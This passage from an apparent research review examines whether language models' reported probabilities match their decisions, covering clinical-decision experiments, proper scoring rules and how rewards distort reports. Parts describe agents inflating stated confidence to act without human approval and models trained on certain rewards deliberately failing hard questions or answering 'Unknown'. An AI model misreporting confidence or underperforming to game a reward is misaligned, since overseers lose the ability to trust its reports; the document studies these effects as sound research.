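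Belief is a matter of degree, depending on how well a model's answers in one situation predict its answers in another. If they predicted nothing, there would be no point in attributing beliefs to the model. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) proposes to build tests of this consistency systematically from theorems like Savage's. It also warns that a model can be perfectly coherent and still pursue the wrong objectives.

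*LLMs Can Never Be Ideally Rational* argues that any system that works by predicting the next word must give incoherent probabilities, which a bookmaker could exploit. If a model puts the probability of a clot at 30% and of no clot at 80%, it should be willing to stake 0.30 points on a bet that returns one point if there is a clot, and 0.80 points on a bet that returns one point if there isn't. It would then stake 1.10 points and be certain to get back only one. This may well show that models fall short of ideal rationality, but people do too, and most philosophers still think people have beliefs.

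*On the attribution of confidence to large language models* (2024) raises the other objection, which is that models plausibly have credences but the usual experimental techniques may not track them. This objection is more serious for a study of safety training. A slightly incoherent credence can still rise from 10% to 30%, but if the technique doesn't track the credence, researchers can't tell whether it rose or whether only the model's report of it changed.

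### Could a model believe its own report?

Yamin and colleagues describe a way to catch reports that can't be a model's credences. Their paper, which has also appeared under the title *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, puts Herrmann and Levinstein's condition of use into practice. The method needs only the model's outputs:

1. Give the model a patient's details and ask for the probability of a disease.
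2. In a separate conversation, give it the same details and ask for a decision, which can be to diagnose the disease, to rule it out or to defer.
3. Record whether the patient really had the disease, without telling the model.
4. Check whether the reports, decisions and outcomes fit together as they would for a rational agent that believed its own reports.

The separate conversations matter because stating a probability can influence a later decision, a known nuisance in experiments on people.

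One check is whether the model's actions reveal information about the outcome that its reports leave out. Suppose a model reports a 10% chance of a clot for each of a hundred patients, ten of whom have one. In the other conversations, it sends 26 of the hundred to a doctor, including eight of the ten with clots. About 31% of the patients it sends have a clot, against under 3% of those it doesn't. If its credence had been 10% for every patient, it could have picked out the sick ones only by luck, so it must have had information separating the two groups that it didn't include in its reports.

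This reasoning holds however the model weighs the two errors. A very cautious model would send all hundred patients and a very relaxed one would send none, but both would treat the sick and the healthy alike. More generally, a rational agent's choice depends on its credence, its utilities and perhaps some randomness. Among patients the agent considers equally likely to be ill, the utilities are the same and the randomness is unrelated to who is ill, so each action must be equally likely for the sick and the healthy. The argument also holds for an agent that overweights small risks and treats every 10% as if it were 20%, because it would do so for all hundred patients.

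The other check is whether actions shift systematically as the report rises. If u stands for utility and p for credence, the advantage of warning over silence is

p × [u(warn, clot) − u(silence, clot)] + (1 − p) × [u(warn, no clot) − u(silence, no clot)].

Whatever the four utilities are, this is a straight line in p, so as the reported probability goes up, the share of warnings should either keep rising or keep falling, apart from noise. When there are more than two possible actions, Yamin and colleagues also assume that offering a third doesn't change the relative popularity of the other two.

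A model can pass without being sincere. If it stated random numbers and acted at random, its actions would provide no information missing from its reports. Failure also doesn't always mean that a model is holding information back. It might refer older patients more readily at the same risk because it gives more weight to avoiding a missed illness in them. Since older patients are ill more often, its referrals would then correlate with the outcomes. The researchers therefore repeated the first check, accounting for the patients' details.

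Both checks would also miss the simplest form of the report hypothesis, in which a model says 30% whenever its credence is 10%, 49% whenever it is 20%, and so on, always with a higher report for a higher credence. The model would still have the same credence for all patients with the same report, and higher reports would still go with more warnings, so it would pass. In line with this, when Yamin and colleagues recalibrated the reported probabilities, the results of the first check didn't change. That check is better at detecting reports that are inflated unevenly. If a model said 30% to every user who was about to take a risk, whether its credence was 5% or 25%, its decisions could still distinguish between patients with the same report.

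Yamin and colleagues applied the checks to four clinical tasks. Two used real patients' data, on structural heart disease and diabetes, and two used cases generated from a paediatric expert's probability models of fever and infant crying. For each task they sampled 200 patients and asked each question five times. Strictly speaking, all 16 combinations of model and task failed the first check. To measure how badly, they predicted each decision from the reported probability alone, then from the reported probability and the true diagnosis together. The table gives the percentage by which adding the diagnosis reduced the prediction error. A higher percentage means the decisions contained more information that the reported probability left out.

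| Model | Heart disease | Infant crying | Fever | Diabetes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 16 | 15 | 13 | 3 |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 4 | 12 | 5 | 0 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 5 | 1 | 23 | −2 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 3 | 1 | 8 | 12 |

More reasoning brought GPT-5's reports closer to its actions in every task. Taking the patients' details into account usually made the numbers smaller, which suggests that some of the gap came from preferences about particular kinds of patients. But a significant improvement remained in 12 of the 16 combinations.

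The models did better on the second check. For the choice between diagnosing a disease and ruling it out, 15 of the 16 combinations had no significant reversals. The exception was Llama on diabetes, where half of the comparisons were reversed. Reversals were more common when one of the options was to defer, though GPT-5 with high reasoning had none. Deferral is a middle option between the two diagnoses, and a model might choose it for reasons that have little to do with the probability of disease.

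The researchers also told the models that their answers would be scored by one rule or another. The beliefs that GPT-5 and DeepSeek reported changed about as much as when the same question was simply repeated, while Llama's changed more than twice as much. In a comparable experiment, over half of the human subjects failed to keep their beliefs separate from the prizes at stake. Every model's reported beliefs changed more when it was prompted to reason like a Bayesian.

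The final test was whether each model's probabilities were consistent with one another. If the chance of a clot is 20% when the calf is warm and 5% when it isn't, and half of such calves are warm, a model that hasn't been told whether the calf is warm should give 12.5%. All the models, including those whose reported probabilities best matched their actions, were typically much less consistent than a simple statistical predictor trained on the same data. A model can evidently act on its stated probabilities even when they are inconsistent with one another.

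### One number behind sixteen answers

Smolin and Wilder treated the belief about each case as a hidden number and inferred it from many answers rather than from any single one. Three of their 16 questions asked for the probability, once as a number, once as a choice between five ranges and once on a scale from "very unlikely" to "very likely". The other 13 asked for decisions. One simply asked for a decision, such as whether to screen a patient for kidney disease, and the other 12 specified when to say yes.

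Those 12 came in four sets of three, and the three in each set were equivalent. In one set, the model was asked either to screen anyone with at least a 10% chance of disease, to treat a missed case as nine times as bad as a needless screening, or to consider a bet that wins nine points if the patient is ill and loses one if not. By the threshold rule, an agent that minimises expected loss should switch from no to yes at a 10% chance of disease in all three.

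For each decision, the statistical model assumes that

log odds of "yes" = α + β × log odds of z,

where β is positive. Together α and β fix the value of z at which the model is equally likely to say yes or no, and β determines how sharply it switches. The numerical report sets the scale, because z has to equal the average probability that the model would state. Smolin and Wilder fitted the curves on most of the cases. For cases they had set aside, they worked out z from the three probability questions alone and predicted the decisions, then did the same in the other direction.

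For highly capable models, the number explained between 60 and 90% of the variation in the held-out answers. The nine models ranged from Gemma 3 4B, a small open model, to GPT-5.6 Terra, and the fit tended to improve with general capability. Weak models' decisions depended loosely on z, while strong models came close to switching at a fixed threshold. For the best models, the curves also explained roughly 60 to 80% of the variation in decisions from a domain and a style of question that Smolin and Wilder had left out of the fitting.

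Adding a second hidden number made no detectable difference. A report that is always inflated in the same way can be described without a second number, so this result doesn't count against separate internal estimates for reporting and for acting. Verbal probabilities also did well, and in the most capable models the numerical report alone gave more than 90% of the predictive performance of all the other answers combined.

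A model's reports can predict its decisions without being on the right scale. The thresholds at which it acts help check the scale, so they are perhaps the most useful part of the study for questions about training. Suppose a model says 30% when its credence is 10%. If it is told to act at 10%, it will start acting when it reports 30%, so its fitted threshold will be 30%. In Smolin and Wilder's comparison of three models, GPT-5.6 Terra's thresholds were closest to the instructed ones and hardly depended on the wording. This is some evidence that Terra's reports aren't heavily padded, at least in these domains. Weaker models often had the wrong threshold because they followed the instructions badly, so a mismatch would be harder to interpret.

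Wilder asks whether a belief belongs to the trained network, the network with a particular prompt, or the network partway through a conversation. In another experiment, Smolin and Wilder had two models reason about a case five separate times, then continue from each piece of reasoning five times and give a probability. About half of the variation in the answers to a given case came from differences between the pieces of reasoning. Some of what looks like a model's credence therefore forms while it is reasoning. Comparing two versions of a model requires many samples per question, because chance differences in reasoning could otherwise be mistaken for an effect of training.

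These results all concern one-off decisions about yes-or-no facts. Smolin and Wilder acknowledge that a sceptic could accept every result and still deny that the number is a belief.

### Bets, deferrals and hidden costs

Most tests of calibration can't show whether a model acts on its probabilities. In a question-answering test, the belief and the scored answer are the same output, as *Confident at the moment of action* (2026) points out. In *Incoherent Beliefs & Inconsistent Actions in Large Language Models*, Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025) let models bet and found that they often bet against their stated beliefs. Sun and colleagues note in their account of the study that good calibration did not guarantee consistent actions.

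A bet in the wrong direction is stronger evidence of inconsistency than a refusal to bet, because risk aversion could explain turning down a good bet but not taking a bad one. The model might still have misread the market, as GPT-4o seems to have misread the request for odds. *Confident at the moment of action* found that a model's stated belief can also disagree with its move in a game with hidden information, and describes similar contradictions when models decide whether to use a tool and when they respond to a user who challenges an answer.

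When a model's actions differ from its reports in a regular way, the way it weighs errors may explain the difference. In a May 2026 paper, Yamin and colleagues inferred models' costs from their diagnoses, using the same four models and four diseases. They assumed that each decision has an expected cost, which depends on the reported probability and on three unknown costs, for a false alarm, a missed disease and a deferral. They also assumed that the chance of choosing an action falls exponentially as its expected cost rises. They then searched for the costs that made the model's actual decisions most probable.

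A missed disease typically counted for roughly twice as much as a false alarm, and a deferral for roughly a fifth as much as a false alarm. These rough estimates come from a robustness check in which averaging five probability reports changed the first ratio by a median of 0.033 (1.9%) and the second by a median of 0.0035 (1.6%). In several combinations of model and task, the estimated weight of a deferral was near zero because the model almost always deferred.

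When asked directly, the models typically put a higher penalty on missed diseases than their decisions implied. The next table shows how often a model's decisions matched the best choice under the penalties it stated, under the penalties inferred from its decisions, and under the inferred penalties when the prompt also included the model's own earlier probability.

| Model | Stated costs | Inferred costs | Inferred costs, own probability in prompt |
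|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 24% | 82% | 87% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 58% | 75% | 100% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 41% | 73% | 95% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 55% | 61% | 85% |

The inferred costs have a built-in advantage because the researchers chose them to fit the decisions. To get the stated costs, they asked what the relative costs *should* be, and a model might reasonably recommend one set of weights for a clinic and use another itself. Still, a user who asked GPT-5 about its priorities would have learned little about how it would decide.

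The size of the gap measured between a model's stated preferences and its choices depends on the method. *Mind the Gap* (Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2026) found that when models could abstain from choosing, they did so often enough to push the correlation between the two to around zero or below. Putting a model's stated preferences into its instructions didn't reliably bring its choices into line with them.

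The last column of the table shows that adding a probability to the prompt made the models more decisive, even when they had produced that probability themselves from the same evidence. This matters for safety training because it means some of their deferring depended on whether the prompt mentioned a probability, and not only on how likely they thought the disease was. But the prompt didn't include the estimate's source, so the models may have mistaken it for an expert's.

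Yamin and colleagues also tested whether they could change the costs a model assigns to errors without changing its beliefs, and vice versa. When they specified costs in the prompt, the model's implied costs usually moved in the right direction, but often by the wrong amount. For GPT-5 with high reasoning, they moved in the wrong direction in 12.5% of settings. The researchers then predicted how much the instruction would help, assuming that beliefs had stayed fixed and using the costs the model had actually adopted. Their predictions correlated at 0.91 with the real improvement. The instruction seems to have changed how the model weighed errors much as intended.

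Giving the models the correct probability had a less clear-cut effect. Predictions that assumed the models' weighting of errors stayed fixed correlated negatively with the actual improvement (−0.26). The correlation reached 0.75 only when the predictions allowed that weighting to change too. The intervention aimed at belief had also changed how the models weighed errors. Training aimed at how a model weighs errors could plausibly change its beliefs too, though a prompt is a poor stand-in for training.

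The probabilities that models reported also changed when the question mentioned the stakes, but by very different amounts. For GPT-5 with high reasoning, the reports changed by about 0.09 when the question was repeated and by 0.11 when the stakes were added. For Llama, they changed by about 0.10 and 0.22. A test for pessimism should therefore ask for the probability both with and without mentioning the stakes, since a rise that appears only when they are mentioned is more likely to be a change in what the model reports than in what it believes.

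None of these studies compares a model before and after safety training, so they can't establish whether training caused the mismatches they found. Smolin and Wilder's questions would suit such a comparison well, because the fitted thresholds could help show whether training made the model report higher probabilities than it believes or raised its credences themselves. If training only inflated the reports, the fitted thresholds should rise above the instructed ones. If it raised the credences, reports and decisions would shift together and the thresholds would still match the instructions. Researchers could then detect the distortion only by checking how many of the patients were really ill.

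## Proper scoring rules and where they fail

A scoring rule assigns a reward or penalty by comparing a stated probability with what happened. Researchers use scoring rules to evaluate forecasts, and developers can use them as rewards in training. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) defines a rule as proper if a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting her credence, and as strictly proper if every other report has a worse expected score.

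Suppose a model reports a probability q that a patient has a clot. The Brier score gives a penalty of (1 − q)² if she has one and q² if she doesn't. The logarithmic score gives −log q if she has one and −log(1 − q) if she doesn't. Pre-training uses this second kind of penalty. Brier penalties never exceed 1, but logarithmic penalties have no upper limit. If the patient has a clot, a report of 0.1% receives a penalty of almost 1 under the Brier score and 6.9 under the logarithmic score.

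To prove that the Brier score is proper, suppose the model's credence is p. Its expected penalty is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = q² − 2pq + p = (q − p)² + p(1 − p).

The report does not affect the last term, and (q − p)² is zero when q = p and positive otherwise, so the Brier score is strictly proper. If a model's credence is 10%, its expected penalty is 0.09 for reporting 10% and 0.13 for reporting 30%. Reporting its credence minimizes the model's penalty only on average. For a patient who turns out to have a clot, the 30% report receives a lower penalty.

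Some rules that look reasonable aren't proper. Suppose a model reports a probability q that the patient has a clot, and earns q points if she has one and 1 − q if she doesn't. If its credence is 10%, its expected score is 0.82 for reporting 10% but 0.90 for reporting 0%, so the rule encourages exaggeration. A rule that checks only whether the report was on the right side of 50% is proper but not strictly proper. A model with a credence of 10% would have the same expected score whether it reported 1%, 10% or 49%.

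### A score as an average over many users

Proper scores are closely related to the decision thresholds that govern warnings. Suppose there is one user for every threshold t between 0 and 1, and each user sees a doctor if the reported probability of a clot is above their t. Suppose also that a wasted visit gives that user a loss of t and a missed clot gives a loss of 1 − t, so that the threshold rule gives t as the right threshold.

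If there is a clot, the users with thresholds above q stay at home, and their losses add up to

∫ (1 − t) dt from q to 1 = (1 − q)²/2.

If there is no clot, the users with thresholds below q go to the doctor for nothing, and their losses add up to

∫ t dt from 0 to q = q²/2.

These are exactly half the Brier penalties, so the number that minimises the Brier score is also the most useful one for a population of users whose thresholds are spread evenly from 0 to 1.

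Mark Schervish proved a theorem, which Gneiting and Raftery restate, that under some technical conditions every proper score for a yes-or-no event is a weighted sum of losses like these. The score is strictly proper if every range of thresholds has some weight. The logarithmic score gives threshold t a weight of 1/(t(1 − t)), so a user who would act at a 1% risk counts about 25 times as much as one who would act at 50%.

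When a model with an accurate credence of 10% reports 30%, it misleads only users whose threshold for going to the doctor is between 10% and 30%. They make a trip that isn't worth it to them. A user with a threshold of 5% would have gone anyway, and one with a threshold of 50% stays at home either way.

The theorem also shows how developers can favour caution without rewarding dishonest reports. They can put extra weight on low thresholds, which penalises the model more for errors that affect users who would act on small risks. As long as the other thresholds keep some weight, the best report is still the model's credence.

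Sun and colleagues used the same connection to compare the probabilities models report with the choices they make. They asked models to decide at nine thresholds from 10% to 90%. The point where the answer switched from yes to no showed the credence implied by the decisions. The models could generally estimate probabilities with reasonable accuracy but sometimes failed to turn those estimates into decisions that fit the consequences of being wrong.

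### What a reward for caution does to the report

Suppose that a developer trains a model on the Brier score but adds a small reward for high risk estimates, perhaps because raters find them more responsible. The model now earns λq on top of its score, where λ is a positive number. Its expected reward is

−(q − p)² − p(1 − p) + λq.

The slope of this expression with respect to q is −2(q − p) + λ, which is zero at

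q = p + λ/2.

With λ = 0.2, the best report is 10 percentage points above the credence, so a model with a 10% credence in a clot reports 20%. Reporting 20% instead of 10% lowers its accuracy score by 0.01 points but adds 0.02 to the rest of its reward. Under the logarithmic score, the best report satisfies q − p = λq(1 − q), so the gap between report and credence shrinks as the report approaches 0 or 1.

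| Credence | Best report, Brier score with λ = 0.2 | Best report, logarithmic score with λ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 11% | 1.2% |
| 10% | 20% | 12% |
| 50% | 60% | 55% |
| 90% | 100% | 92% |

Under the Brier score, the model overstates a 1% risk elevenfold. Many of the harms that safety training addresses are rare, so the distortion would matter most at low probabilities.

If the model's credence is still 10%, someone who knew λ could recover it by subtracting 10 points from the report, at least for reports below 100%.

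A bonus for reaching a cut-off does more damage. If the model gets 0.04 points for any report of at least 30%, it scores higher on average by reporting 30% whenever its credence is between 10% and 30%, because the inaccuracy loses it less than 0.04 points. All credences in that range then produce the same report, so no correction can recover the original credence.

*The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma* (Lovén, Do and colleagues, 2026) proves a general result of this kind for AI agents that need approval to act. Each agent states its confidence that an action will succeed, and a higher number makes approval more likely. The agent's reward combines a strictly proper score with a payoff for acting without human approval. Under this reward, honest reporting is the best policy only if the chance of approval is the same for every report. For the Brier score, the inflation in stated confidence scales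 as w_A/(2w_C), where w_A is the weight on autonomy and w_C the weight on calibration, which has the same form as λ/2.

Suppose a coding agent must state at least 90% confidence to act without approval, and its true chance of success is 80%. Claiming 90% worsens its expected Brier score by 0.01, so it should exaggerate if acting without approval is worth more than that. The trilemma of the title is that an agent facing such a cut-off can't combine choosing the most useful action, reporting its confidence accurately and always acting without approval if it can't do some tasks reliably. It can combine any two. For instance, it could report its confidence accurately and always act without approval by choosing only safe but less useful actions.

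Lovén and colleagues also tested the prediction in 540 configurations by sampling several answers from a model and keeping the one with the highest reward. All five of their hypotheses held up, and the results replicated in two more families of open models, although their method exaggerates the largest effects. Selecting answers this way differs from training, but both favour answers with higher rewards. Small inflation is also hard to detect, because the number of observations needed grows with the inverse square of its size.

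A model will overstate danger if the developer also rewards high risk estimates, and understate it if the developer also rewards acting without approval. Lovén and colleagues suggest, as one remedy, separating the role of estimating risk from the role of deciding. This resembles the guardrail of Bengio and colleagues, where the system that estimates the risk gains nothing from the decision.

### Forecasters with a stake in the event

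An expert who stands to gain or lose from an event may have reason to misreport its probability, even when nobody pays her for a particular number. *Separating Probability Elicitation from Utilities* (Kadane and Winkler, 1988) compares three ways of eliciting a probability from such experts: lotteries, scoring rules and promissory notes. If an extra dollar is always worth the same to the expert, she does best by reporting honestly under all three, even with a stake in the event. If the value of an extra dollar depends on how much she already has, a stake can distort her report under all three. Scoring rules and promissory notes can then distort it even without a stake, though the distortion in that case disappears as the payments become very small.

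The size of the distortion follows from a condition in Armantier and Treich (2010), *Eliciting Beliefs*. At the best report under any smooth proper score,

reported odds = believed odds × (value of an extra dollar if the event happens / its value if the event doesn't happen).

Suppose a flood would halve a homeowner's wealth, making each dollar worth twice as much to her. If the scoring rule pays small amounts, she should double the odds she reports, giving an 18% chance of a flood when she believes 10%. She is using the scoring rule as insurance, since a high report pays best if the flood happens. Smaller payments won't make her honest, because a dollar would still be worth twice as much to her after a flood. Her reports look like those of the pessimistic model that multiplies the odds of harm by a fixed number, although her beliefs are accurate.

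Risk aversion has a different effect when the forecaster has no other stake in the outcome. Armantier and Treich proved that under the standard scores it pulls reports towards 50%, because a report near the middle makes the payment depend less on the outcome. Suppose a forecaster's only wealth is her payment, which is 1 minus the Brier penalty, and the value she places on an extra dollar is inversely proportional to her wealth. She should report about 22% when she believes 10%, and about 78% when she believes 90%. If we asked her only about rare disasters, she would seem more pessimistic than she is.

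In their experiment, people estimated the chances of various rolls of two ten-sided dice and were paid by a quadratic score, a version of the Brier score. Higher payments made the reports more biased. Without payment, the reports were less biased but noisier. People promised a bonus if the event happened reported significantly lower probabilities, as the theory predicts for risk-averse people who already stand to gain from the event. When people could also bet on an event, those who bet more on it misreported its probability more.

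One proposed correction, described by Sandroni and Shmaya, offers two possible rewards and uses a proper score to set the probability of getting the larger one. An expert who cares only about getting the larger reward should then be honest, whatever her attitude to risk. Harrison, Martínez-Correa and colleagues (2014) note in *Eliciting Subjective Probability Distributions with Binary Lotteries* that, in theory, risk attitudes have a surprisingly small effect when people report a whole distribution for a continuous quantity, so the problem may be less serious in that case. But the scheme doesn't remove a stake in the outcome, because the homeowner would still value the larger reward more after a flood.

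Another way to correct reports is to measure how someone misreports known probabilities, such as those of dice rolls, and then reverse that distortion in their other reports. This takes a lot of work for each person. It would also fail for a model that inflates its estimates only when the topic is dangerous, because its reports about dice would be accurate.

A model in training most closely resembles an expert who values every dollar equally, since reinforcement learning aims for a high average reward. A stake in the outcome should therefore not distort the model's reports by itself. If a developer subtracts a point whenever a patient suffers, and the report can't affect whether she suffers, the penalty is the same for every report, so the model still scores best by reporting its credence.

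But a medical estimate is meant to affect what the patient does. Suppose the user will see a doctor only if the model reports at least 20%, the visit would prevent the harm, and the model loses a point if an untreated clot harms her. If the model's credence is 10%, reporting 20% lowers its expected accuracy score by 0.01 points but also lowers its expected penalty for harm by 0.10. Penalising harm can therefore encourage inflated estimates even if nobody rewards high numbers directly. This seems to me the most natural way for safety training to distort reports, but it can happen only if the reward depends on what users do next.

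### Describing a score and training on it

A prompt can describe a scoring rule without applying it. Sun and colleagues gave models the formula for a quadratic score and told them that reporting their true subjective probability would earn the most, but the models received no payment and their weights stayed the same, whatever they answered. Armantier and Treich, by contrast, paid people more for better reports. For a model, a scoring rule described in a prompt is just another instruction, which may be why it had so little effect on GPT-5 and DeepSeek in Yamin and colleagues' tests.

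In training, the score changes the weights. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had a model answer a question, state its confidence q that the answer was right, and receive

1 − (1 − q)² if it was right, and −q² if it was wrong.

The reward is one point for a correct answer minus the Brier penalty. If an answer has probability p of being right, stating a confidence of p maximizes the expected reward, which is then p − p(1 − p) = p². Since p² rises with p, the model should also give the answer most likely to be right.

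The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which requires combining facts from several paragraphs. In two thirds of the questions, they removed one or both of the paragraphs the model needed. They measured calibration by expected calibration error, which sorts answers into bins by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy. Training for correctness alone left an error of 0.37, and adding the Brier penalty cut it to 0.03. Accuracy barely changed, at 63.0% without the penalty and 62.1% with it. On mathematics, the calibration error fell from 0.26 to 0.10.

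Prompting helped much less than training on the score. When Damani and colleagues asked the correctness-trained model to analyse its uncertainty before stating its confidence, its error fell only from 0.37 to 0.34. The model trained on the score had an error of 0.09 even without that analysis. Its improvement carried over only partly to other subjects, with an average error of 0.21 on six other datasets, compared with 0.46 for the correctness-trained model. It could also still be highly confident in several answers that contradicted one another.

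Training has to reward accuracy as well as calibration. A model trained on the Brier score alone can get a perfect score by giving an answer it knows is wrong and stating zero confidence in it. Adding a reward for accuracy doesn't fix this if the Brier penalty counts twice as much. An honest answer with probability p of being correct then has an expected reward of p − 2p(1 − p), which is negative when p is below 50%, so the model earns more by deliberately failing the harder questions. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, found that this happens in practice. The table shows the accuracy of Qwen 2.5 3B on a similar version of HotpotQA.

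| Reward | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 63% | 43% | 21% |
| Correctness minus Brier penalty | 63% | 42% | 20% |
| Correctness minus twice the Brier penalty | 53% | 23% | 10% |
| Correctness minus logarithmic penalty | 20% | 6% | 2% |
| Brier penalty alone | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Some of the models ended up answering "Unknown" with a confidence of zero. They were perfectly calibrated and no use to anyone.

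Tan and colleagues also showed that a strictly proper score can push reports in one direction if training doesn't reach the optimum. Some proper scores penalise a report slightly above the credence less than one equally far below it. Models trained on such scores tended to be more confident than models trained on scores with the opposite imbalance. A proper score that favours caution by putting extra weight on low thresholds penalises overestimating a risk less than underestimating it by the same amount, so an imperfectly trained model may report too much danger.

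Scoring the answer and the confidence together makes it hard to tell what training changed. In *Rewarding Doubt*, Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem by generating each answer first, holding it fixed and applying a logarithmic score only to the confidence. The model stated its confidence on a scale from 0 to 10. On the trivia questions used for training, the calibration error of Llama 3 8B fell from 0.346 to 0.023, while its accuracy stayed at 63%. On medical exam questions, the error fell from 0.448 to 0.115. On commonsense questions, calibration didn't improve, though the model's confidence became better at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones.

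A probe trained on the model's activations did about as well on the trivia questions, with an error of 0.019. Bani-Harouni and colleagues conclude that the model already had information about whether its answers were right and learned to express it. If so, training on the score mainly changed the model's reports, although the probe could have learned some of that information from its labels. A harmful reward might likewise change the reports but not the underlying information.

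Reinforcement learning can only reward reports that a model sometimes produces. Yaldiz, Spiliopoulou and colleagues (*Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs*) sampled answers from three models that reasoned before choosing an option. The models gave their final choice a token probability above 0.99 at least 94% of the time, so there were almost no low-confidence answers to reward. The researchers adjusted the token probabilities directly, which cut the calibration error by up to 9 percentage points. *RL-ARC*, from October 2026, keeps the reward of correctness minus the Brier penalty but uses confidence stated during the reasoning as well as in the final answer.

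These projects mostly score a model's confidence in its own answers. To train a model to estimate the risk of blood clots accurately, developers would need to score its estimates against records of which patients had clots.

### Detecting a shift towards harm

An overall calibration error doesn't show whether a model exaggerates danger in particular. A better test uses logistic regression, which fits the line

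log odds of the event = a + b × log odds of the report

to a set of reports and outcomes. If the reports are calibrated, the intercept a is 0 and the slope b is 1. A negative intercept with a slope of 1 means that events happen less often than the model reports. For example, a model that turns a true 10% into 30% multiplies the odds by about 3.9, and if it does the same at every level of risk, the intercept is −1.35. A slope below 1 means that the reports are too extreme, which is overconfidence. A slope above 1 means that they are too close to 50%.

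Researchers should fit the line separately for harmful events and for neutral ones, such as whether a parcel will arrive by Friday. If both intercepts are negative, the model overestimates the chance of events in general. A pessimistic shift would make the intercept for harmful events more negative than the one for neutral events. To attribute the shift to safety training, researchers would have to compare the intercepts for the same events before and after that training.

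Pooling the events can hide the problem completely. Suppose a model makes 200 forecasts about harmful events and 200 about neutral ones, and always reports either 30% or 70%.

| Report | Harmful events that happened | Neutral events that happened | All events that happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 20 of 100 | 40 of 100 | 60 of 200 (30%) |
| 70% | 60 of 100 | 80 of 100 | 140 of 200 (70%) |

The pooled calibration error is zero, even though the model overestimates the probability of every harmful event by 10 percentage points and underestimates that of every neutral one by the same amount. The measure that Tan and colleagues call calibration bias, accuracy minus average confidence, would also be zero, because the average report equals the share of events that happened. The errors are visible in the separate regressions, where both slopes are about 1.06 but the intercept is −0.49 for harmful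 events and +0.49 for neutral ones. The model therefore overstates the odds of harm by a factor of about 1.6.

Correcting both biases would reduce the model's average Brier penalty only slightly, from 0.21 to 0.20. Training on the score would reward the correction, but the reward would be small compared with the variation in scores caused by chance in individual outcomes.

The intercept can mislead if the slope is far from 1, because it measures the distortion at reports of 50% and most harms are much rarer. A model that pulls every report towards 50% might turn 10% into 25% and 90% into 75%. Its intercept would be zero and its slope 2, yet it would exaggerate every rare harm. Researchers should therefore choose harmful and neutral events that are about equally common, and compare the fitted lines over the range of reports the model actually gives. They should also plot the data, since some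 distortions don't follow a straight line. For example, a reward of λq under the Brier score adds the same number of percentage points to most reports, which multiplies the odds by far more at 1% than at 50%.

Researchers could distinguish a padded report from a distorted credence by running the regression twice, once on the model's stated probabilities and once on the credences implied by its decisions. This works only if the model bases its decisions on the penalties it is given. If safety training lowered the intercept for harmful events only in the regression on stated probabilities, that would suggest padding.

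## Does training a model's choices change its beliefs?

Safety training rewards recommendations, refusals and warnings, and seldom scores a model's probability estimates. If the model's estimates of risk change too, the change has to spread from answers that training rewarded to answers it didn't.

### What a reward changes directly

When developers train a language model by reinforcement learning, they usually penalise it for moving away from the original model. For a given prompt, the aim is to find the probabilities π(y) of the possible answers y that maximise

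average reward − β × KL(π, π₀).

Here π₀ stands for the original model's probabilities. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of log(π(y)/π₀(y)) over the new model's answers. It is zero if the probabilities have not changed. The coefficient β sets the penalty for each unit of divergence.

At the optimum, moving a little probability from one answer to another can't help. If r(y) is the reward for answer y, then r(y) − β log(π(y)/π₀(y)) must be the same for every answer. Solving for π(y) gives

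π(y) = π₀(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z,

where Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to one. *EXACT* (2026) sets out the derivation in full and proves that this optimum is the only one.

Suppose the original model calls a sore calf "dangerous" 10% of the time and "harmless" the rest. If "dangerous" earns 1 more unit of reward than "harmless" and β is 0.5, training multiplies the odds of "dangerous" by e², or about 7.4. The odds rise from 0.11 to 0.82, so the probability rises from 10% to about 45%. With β at 1, it would rise only to 23%.

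*Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) points out that the formula has the shape of Bayes' rule, with the original model as the prior and exp(r/β) in place of the likelihood. A blood test result 7.4 times as common in people with clots as in people without them would multiply the odds of a clot by 7.4, but the reward contains no information about this patient's leg. The reward changes how often the model says a word, much as the relative harm of two possible mistakes multiplies the odds in a choice. Practical algorithms only approximate the change that the formula describes.

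The formula applies to each prompt separately. Suppose training included prompts that asked for the probability of a clot, and gave every answer the same reward. The optimum for those prompts would be the original model's answers, and the penalty would keep the model there. If training leaves such prompts out, neither the reward nor the penalty applies to them. The answers may still change, because training changes the weights that produce them, but the formula doesn't determine how much or in which direction. That depends on generalization, the way a network extends what it learned on some prompts to others.

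A reward for advice can also inflate an estimate that appears in the same response. Suppose the original model writes an estimate before it gives advice. Four times out of five it estimates 10%, then recommends a doctor 20% of the time. The rest of the time it estimates 30%, then recommends a doctor 90% of the time. Suppose training then rewards the recommendation as before, whatever the estimate. At the new optimum, 43% of responses contain the 30% estimate, up from 20%, because those responses more often end in the rewarded advice. The average estimate rises from 14% to about 18.5%, although nobody rewarded high estimates. The formula doesn't determine whether the model would also give a higher number to someone who asked only for the probability.

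### Training on decisions

Sun and colleagues tested this kind of transfer directly in September 2026. They trained small models to make better decisions, then asked for probabilities in separate conversations. To see what had improved, they split the model's regret, which is how much worse its action is than the best one, into two parts. Belief loss is how much worse the expected outcome is from acting on the probability the model reports than from acting on the one the evidence supports. The optimization residual is how much worse the expected outcome is from the model's actual action than from acting on its reported probability.

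Suppose the evidence supports a 10% chance of a clot, and the loss is 2 for a false alarm and 8 for a missed clot. The threshold for warning is then a 20% chance. At 10%, the expected loss is 1.8 for warning and 0.8 for silence.

| Report | Action | Belief loss | Optimization residual | Total regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | warn | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 10% | warn | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 30% | stay silent | 1 | −1 | 0 |
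| 18% | stay silent | 0 | 0 | 0 |

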